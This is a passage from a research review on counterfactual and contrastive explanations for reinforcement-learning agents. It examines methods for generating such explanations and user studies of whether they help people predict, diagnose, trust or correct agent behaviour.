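The method was tested in five simulated environments. One policy for landing a spacecraft, with an average return of 50, descended slowly at first, then fell quickly and landed near the right-hand flag. The counterfactual policy with a target of 100 descended more evenly and landed slightly further left, while the one with a target of −50 landed further right. In a pole-balancing task, the method brought a policy with a return of 368 close to each of three targets. It took an average of 1,340 updates to lower the return to 250 but only 108 to lower it to 50, so the number of updates is a poor guide to how close a policy was to performing differently.

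A developer could use the improved policy directly, so this is actionable in a literal sense. But ordinary training also improves policies, and Deshmukh and colleagues prove that when the target is the highest possible return, their method is equivalent to a standard type of training that limits how much each update can change the policy. The comparison between the old and new policies makes this an explanation, and the developer still has to interpret that comparison.

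Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the return J(π) with a measure of behaviour m(π), and R* with a target level m*:

min over π: |m(π) − m*| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

For tailgating, m could be the average probability that a car does not slow down when the vehicle ahead is close. The result might show that reducing m from 0.7 to 0.1 requires the policy to slow down more often near other vehicles and leaves its other choices almost unchanged. A developer would learn much more about what to fix from this than from a target return. Rachum and colleagues have not implemented the idea, and they warn that several policies may be equally close to the original.

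The behaviour measure uses only the policy's action probabilities in chosen situations, so the method doesn't have to simulate any driving. For the same reason, reaching the target doesn't guarantee fewer crashes. A car that brakes more often might be hit from behind, and the developer would have to run the new policy to find out.

### The blocked lane

Gajcin and Dusparic use a car crash to show why a counterfactual state may not be actionable. The agent's car hits another vehicle, and it would have avoided the crash if it had been in the lane to its left or right. The two counterfactual states look equally close to the actual one, but another car was in the left lane, so the agent could have moved only to the right. To discover this, an explainer has to check which moves were possible in the moments before the crash.

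"It could have moved right" is therefore the better explanation of this crash, but a passenger can't act on it, and an operator could have used it only if warned early enough to take the wheel. It also may not be good advice for the next drive because, as Gajcin and Dusparic acknowledge, the exact conditions are unlikely to recur, and next time the right lane may be blocked.

ACTER's reruns under different chance events only partly address this, because they all start from the same earlier state, with the same cars in the same places. A sequence that passes this check can still fail in slightly different traffic. Advice for the next drive needs a condition, as in "if the gap ahead is closing, move into a free lane", and needs testing from many starting positions.

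A human driver who learns a rule from the explanation of a crash can apply it straight away. A policy that is no longer learning will make the same choice in the same situation, however good the explanation is. The explanation can affect the next drive only if an operator intervenes or a developer changes the policy. A developer who retrains the policy then has to check that the car has not started making mistakes in situations it used to handle well.

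## What experiments with people have found

Finding out whether a counterfactual helps anyone requires an experiment with people, although a program can calculate whether it is valid or reachable. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) cites a review of almost 120 papers on counterfactual explanation, fewer than 20% of which included any test with users. Researchers who study sequential agents have given people tasks ranging from predicting an agent's next move to correcting its mistakes, and the results depend heavily on the task.

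### Predicting and understanding an agent

Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people, who watched clips of an agent playing *StarCraft II*. A quarter of them saw only the clips. The rest could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action, and received one of three kinds of answer: a short causal chain from the action to the reward, a more detailed chain, or a statement of which variables the action was likely to increase. After five clips, everyone watched eight new ones and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned none.

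The average score out of 16 was 10.90 with the short chains, 10.20 with the detailed chains, 8.97 with the statements about variables and 8.53 with no explanation. Only the short chains led to significantly higher scores than no explanation. The averages hardly changed when Madumal and colleagues counted "I don't know" as wrong, so people must rarely have chosen it. The short chains therefore raised the number of correct predictions from about 4.2 to about 5.5 out of eight.

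That is good evidence for causal explanations but little evidence for or against contrastive ones, because participants could ask either kind of question and the results don't separate the two. Among people who received the short chains, those who asked more questions didn't score significantly higher. This is a little surprising if they learned from the answers, though a test on 30 people could easily miss a connection.

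Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in the game where an agent has to shoot a dragon. They analysed the answers of 121 people. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states, each shown with the agent's action and two counterfactual states. They then predicted the agent's action in ten more states without explanations. People who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for GANterfactual-RL, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). But no group made predictions without having seen counterfactuals, so the experiment doesn't show that either method is better than watching the agent.

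Huber and colleagues tested GANterfactual-RL on *Pac-Man* agents with three different rewards. Participants saw five typical screens for each agent and chose up to two objects, such as ghosts or power pills, as the most important to its strategy. One group saw only these screens, while two other groups also saw a counterfactual version of each, generated by either GANterfactual-RL or the method of Olson and colleagues. Out of a maximum score of 3, people without counterfactuals averaged 0.8, those with the method of Olson and colleagues averaged 1.18, and those with GANterfactual-RL averaged 1.65, significantly more than either of the other groups.

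Huber and colleagues expected the older method to mislead people, because its screens often fail to produce the target action. They found no sign of this and concluded that the older method helped too. But they had run a statistical test only for harm, so that conclusion is weaker than the one about GANterfactual-RL.

The analysis also slightly favours the counterfactuals, because Huber and colleagues excluded people who never looked at one, a rule that couldn't apply to the group shown none. This and their other exclusions removed seven of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the older method's group and none from the group without counterfactuals. If all seven had stayed and each had scored only 0.8, the GANterfactual-RL average would still have been about 1.45, so the exclusions probably don't explain most of the gain.

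Showing people the consequences of an agent's actions is another way to convey its priorities. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, trained three driving agents with different rewards for changing lanes, going fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes for each agent and judged which of two rewards it prioritised. They saw COViz videos comparing the agent's chosen action with its second choice, a bar chart of the reward decomposition, or both together. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one of these three types of explanation, and in the second, 49 people saw all three.

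| Explanation | Correct, first study | Satisfaction out of 7, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction out of 7, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a video summary | 31% | 5.40 | – | – |
| COViz | 42% | 4.90 | 40% | 5.16 |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 5.06 | 48% | 5.06 |
| Both | 64% | 5.29 | 63% | 5.04 |

Combining COViz with reward decomposition was clearly the most effective approach in both studies. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study had no such order and gave almost the same result. The scores for COViz and reward decomposition alone are less impressive. Amitai and colleagues describe them as better than random, but guessing between two rewards would be right half the time.

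The differences in satisfaction were not significant, and the least accurate group gave the highest rating. When participants in the second study ranked the explanations, 57% put COViz first and 53% put the combination last. Amitai and colleagues suspect that the combination caused mental overload, and one participant called it too confusing.

### Spotting a flawed agent

Olson and colleagues asked 60 people who weren't experts in machine learning to identify which of two *Space Invaders* agents was malfunctioning. The faulty agent couldn't see its own ship. The participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and answered. They then examined 20 screens from the videos, each shown with a counterfactual screen and an image highlighting the differences, and answered again. Half the participants saw generated counterfactual screens, and the other half saw the most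 similar recorded screens in which the agent took a different action.

| Answer | Generated states: before | Generated states: after | Recorded screens: before | Recorded screens: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the flawed agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Chose the normal agent | 33% | 7% | 30% | 30% |
| Couldn't tell | 10% | 3% | 7% | 23% |
| Chose the flawed agent and named the flaw | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

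The generated states helped a great deal. The fall from 63% to 47% with recorded screens could be due to chance, but those screens were clearly of little use. Someone guessing both the agent and the flaw would be right 12.5% of the time, close to the 17% who succeeded. Yet all 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including those who had just chosen the wrong agent.

The task suited the method unusually well. Olson and colleagues first tried blinding the agent in other ways, but dropped several of these because people could notice the flaw just by watching the agent play. With the flaw they chose, participants only had to notice that the ship never moved. There would be no such clue for an agent that sees everything but takes too many risks.

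Before the final answer, participants also saw a chart of the objects they had said each agent paid attention to, and some said it changed their minds. People who saw generated states most often said they had relied mainly on the highlights. Both groups had the chart and highlights, so these can't account for the difference between the groups.

### Choosing an agent for a task

Someone may need to decide which of several working agents to use. Huber and colleagues tested this decision with the same participants and *Pac-Man* agents. For each pair, participants chose which agent they would use to score points and which to survive as long as possible. The groups did not differ significantly on this task, even though the GANterfactual-RL group had understood the agents' strategies best.

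Huber and colleagues explain that choosing the right agent for a task also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will collect more points, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. Someone may therefore correctly recognise an agent as cautious but wrongly choose it for the task of scoring points.

That explanation fits the dragon game less well. One agent took longer routes with lower costs, and the other finished as quickly as possible regardless of cost. Gajcin and Dusparic asked participants which agent they would choose to keep costs low and which to finish quickly, so the goals directly matched the agents' preferences. Participants who had seen RACCER's explanations chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 59% for those who had seen GANterfactual-RL's. The difference was not significant, and guessing would give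 50%.

A likely reason is that a counterfactual state shows when an agent would act differently but not what it gains or loses by doing so. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* cites controlled studies as evidence that counterfactual explanations improve understanding and support decisions. The *Pac-Man* and dragon experiments support the claim about understanding much better than the claim about decisions.

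### Correcting a failure

If counterfactual explanations are actionable, people who have seen them should be better at preventing failures. Gajcin and Dusparic tested this with simulated car crashes. They recruited 60 people online through Prolific and showed each person ten crashes with explanations generated by ACTER. Half the participants saw which past actions to change and what the car should have done instead. For the other half, the researchers hid the alternatives and showed only which actions to change.

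All participants then saw new crashes without explanations and had to say which action to change and how. Gajcin and Dusparic chose ten crashes, each of which only one alternative sequence would have prevented, and later dropped one because of a display error.

| | Saw alternative actions | Saw only which actions mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Found the responsible action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

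Each group had 30 people who answered nine questions each, so these percentages correspond to 115 and 114 correct answers out of 270 for finding the action, and 46 and 50 for correcting the failure. If we treat the answers as independent, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for the first difference and 6 for the second. The real margins are probably wider, because answers from the same person tend to be related. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

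Gajcin and Dusparic suggest the task was too complex. In earlier studies, people saw one state and its explanation at a time, but in this one they had to connect a series of states and actions with an outcome. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that counterfactuals alone may not be enough to explain such an agent to non-experts, and they hope to repeat the test with people who know reinforcement learning.

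The test was also demanding because participants had to correct crashes they had never seen explained. They had to work out a general rule from ten examples, because the explanations didn't include one. The results therefore don't show whether ACTER helps someone understand the particular crash it explains. They also don't show that the explanations were useless, since both groups received some kind of explanation.

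Participants who saw alternative actions rated their explanations significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, and reported significantly more confidence in their understanding of the agent. They also gave higher ratings for satisfaction, completeness, reliability and trustworthiness, but those differences were not significant. The significant results call for some caution because Gajcin and Dusparic made eight comparisons. A strict correction for that number would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006, and none of the differences would meet it, since the smallest p-value was 0.0085.

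### False confidence

Gajcin and Dusparic call the increase in confidence worrying, because people may rely on a system they don't understand. They also say that Celar and Byrne found the same false confidence with single predictions, but counterfactual explanations made no significant difference to confidence in any of Celar and Byrne's four experiments.

In those experiments, an app judged whether people were under the legal alcohol limit for driving or whether invented chemicals were safe to handle. Participants read 16 decisions with either counterfactual or causal explanations. For example, they might read that a driver would have been over the limit after drinking on an empty stomach (counterfactual) or that the driver was under the limit because of a full stomach (causal). Participants rated how helpful each explanation was and then judged 16 new cases without help.

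| Experiment | People | Task for the new cases | App's decisions | More helpful, by rating | More accurate | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | Predict the app's decision | Right | Counterfactual | No difference | No difference |
| 2 | 173 | Decide whether to drive or to handle the chemical | Right | Counterfactual, but not significantly | Counterfactual | No difference |
| 3a | 184 | Predict the app's decision | Wrong | No difference | No difference | No difference |
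| 3b | 186 | Decide whether to drive or to handle the chemical | Wrong | No difference | No difference | No difference |

As in the ACTER study, people in the first experiment preferred counterfactual explanations even though these didn't improve their predictions. But in the second experiment, where people made decisions for themselves, those who had read counterfactual explanations agreed with the app's correct decisions more often. Celar and Byrne suggest that people use counterfactuals mainly to plan their own behaviour, so the explanations help only when the decision is their own.

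The benefit was limited to good outcomes, such as being under the limit. For bad outcomes, causal explanations led to more accurate decisions. Celar and Byrne think this may be because an explanation has more effect when it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual does so only when the actual outcome was good, since it describes what would have happened instead. If this also applies to sequences of actions, people might learn more from hearing what caused a crash than from hearing how the car could have avoided it. Nobody has tested this in the ACTER task.

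When the app was wrong, people who knew something about alcohol mostly relied on their own knowledge. Their answers agreed with the app's only 42–43% of the time, and they rated its explanations less helpful than people rated the explanations about the invented chemicals. An explanation may therefore do more harm when the user has no knowledge to check it against.

Amitai and colleagues also found no significant differences in confidence between their types of explanation, so the evidence of false confidence for sequential agents comes mainly from one rating in the ACTER study. The evidence is much stronger that people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it helps them.

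### Preference and trust

The *Pac-Man* study shows that people can also underrate explanations that help them. GANterfactual-RL improved participants' understanding, but they were not satisfied with it. Huber and colleagues tested whether satisfaction was higher than in the group without counterfactuals and got a p-value of 0.996, meaning the difference was strongly in the opposite direction. They suggest that the counterfactuals took effort to interpret. Some participants also complained about visual flaws in the generated screens, and no one could ask for a different kind of explanation.

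*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared contrastive explanations with full ones. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent chooses its actions using its beliefs about the world, its goals, and the plans it has committed to. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is not in her office. If someone asks why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card, the contrastive explanation has only two parts: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

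In the experiment, people read about three situations involving a robot making pancakes and three involving a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone after contrastive explanations, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 after full ones. People who received no explanation gave 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either group's ratings. In two of the six situations, they were also more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received full explanations.

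Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones but had no clear advantage over giving no explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust. When participants compared the two types directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. In one situation where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why a robot had used a spatula instead of tossing a pancake. It left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which may have been what people wanted to know. Winikoff concludes that an explanation needs to use the foil the user has in mind, and that the system could ask the user to name it.

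People who trusted technology in general also tended to trust each system more (the correlation was 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone). Winikoff excluded 27 people whose answers to a short question about trust disagreed with their answers to a longer set, so the remaining ratings look more consistent than those of the whole sample. Both systems behaved correctly, so higher trust was appropriate. The experiment did not test whether contrastive explanations would help people distrust a system that was making mistakes.

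In their *StarCraft II* study, Madumal and colleagues found that explanations improved participants' predictions of the agent's actions but had no significant effect on trust. They suggest that people may need more time with an agent, or that their agent wasn't a trustworthy player. If it wasn't, it is good that the explanations didn't lead people to trust it more.

Other researchers have studied only which explanations people prefer. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) reports a study of explanations for smart environments in which 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, chose between a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and none. Before each scene, the researchers reminded participants that the explanations were correct. This makes the comparison of wording cleaner, but participants did not have to decide whether to believe the explanations, as users would.

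### Short sessions and weak comparisons

Most of these experiments used simple games or simulations and took less than an hour. The *StarCraft II* study lasted about 40 minutes, and Celar and Byrne's experiments about 15. Participants saw explanations for between 5 and 20 situations, whereas a plant operator might work with the same controller for years. A single session can't show whether practice would make a confusing explanation easier to use or familiarity with the agent would make it unnecessary.

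Most participants were also lay people, although developers are among the main users of such explanations. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) comes closer to a developer's work. Its 13 participants, graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning, had to find the event that triggered a change in an agent's behaviour. Eight used an interactive tool and five watched a fixed summary. Such small groups can show how people use a tool, but only a very large difference in success could be distinguished from chance.

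Longer studies with experts would still need good comparison groups. In 2025, Singh and colleagues assigned 37 people to receive their explanations and 33 to receive none, and asked both groups to identify why an agent had failed. They also measured satisfaction, trust and mental effort, so their design can reveal whether the explanations affect people's performance and feelings differently. Testing whether counterfactuals are better than some simpler explanation would require a third group.

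In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants had to predict an agent's strategy in a game, in one example by choosing among eight possible plans. One group could look back at earlier states of the game, while the other received causal models of the current situation but couldn't look back. This comparison is more demanding and fairer than giving one group nothing, but the groups differ in two ways. If the causal models did no better than the game's history, they might still help someone who had both.

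Few of these experiments tested what happens when an explanation is wrong. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next move before and after seeing an explanation, and marked any statements they thought the language model had invented. This lets us compare predictions after accurate and inaccurate explanations, and separate the effect of a real error from that of a suspected one. The study also included explanations by a human expert, which show roughly how much any explanation could help. The ACTER study had no such benchmark, so we can't tell whether its participants would have corrected many more crashes with the best possible explanation.
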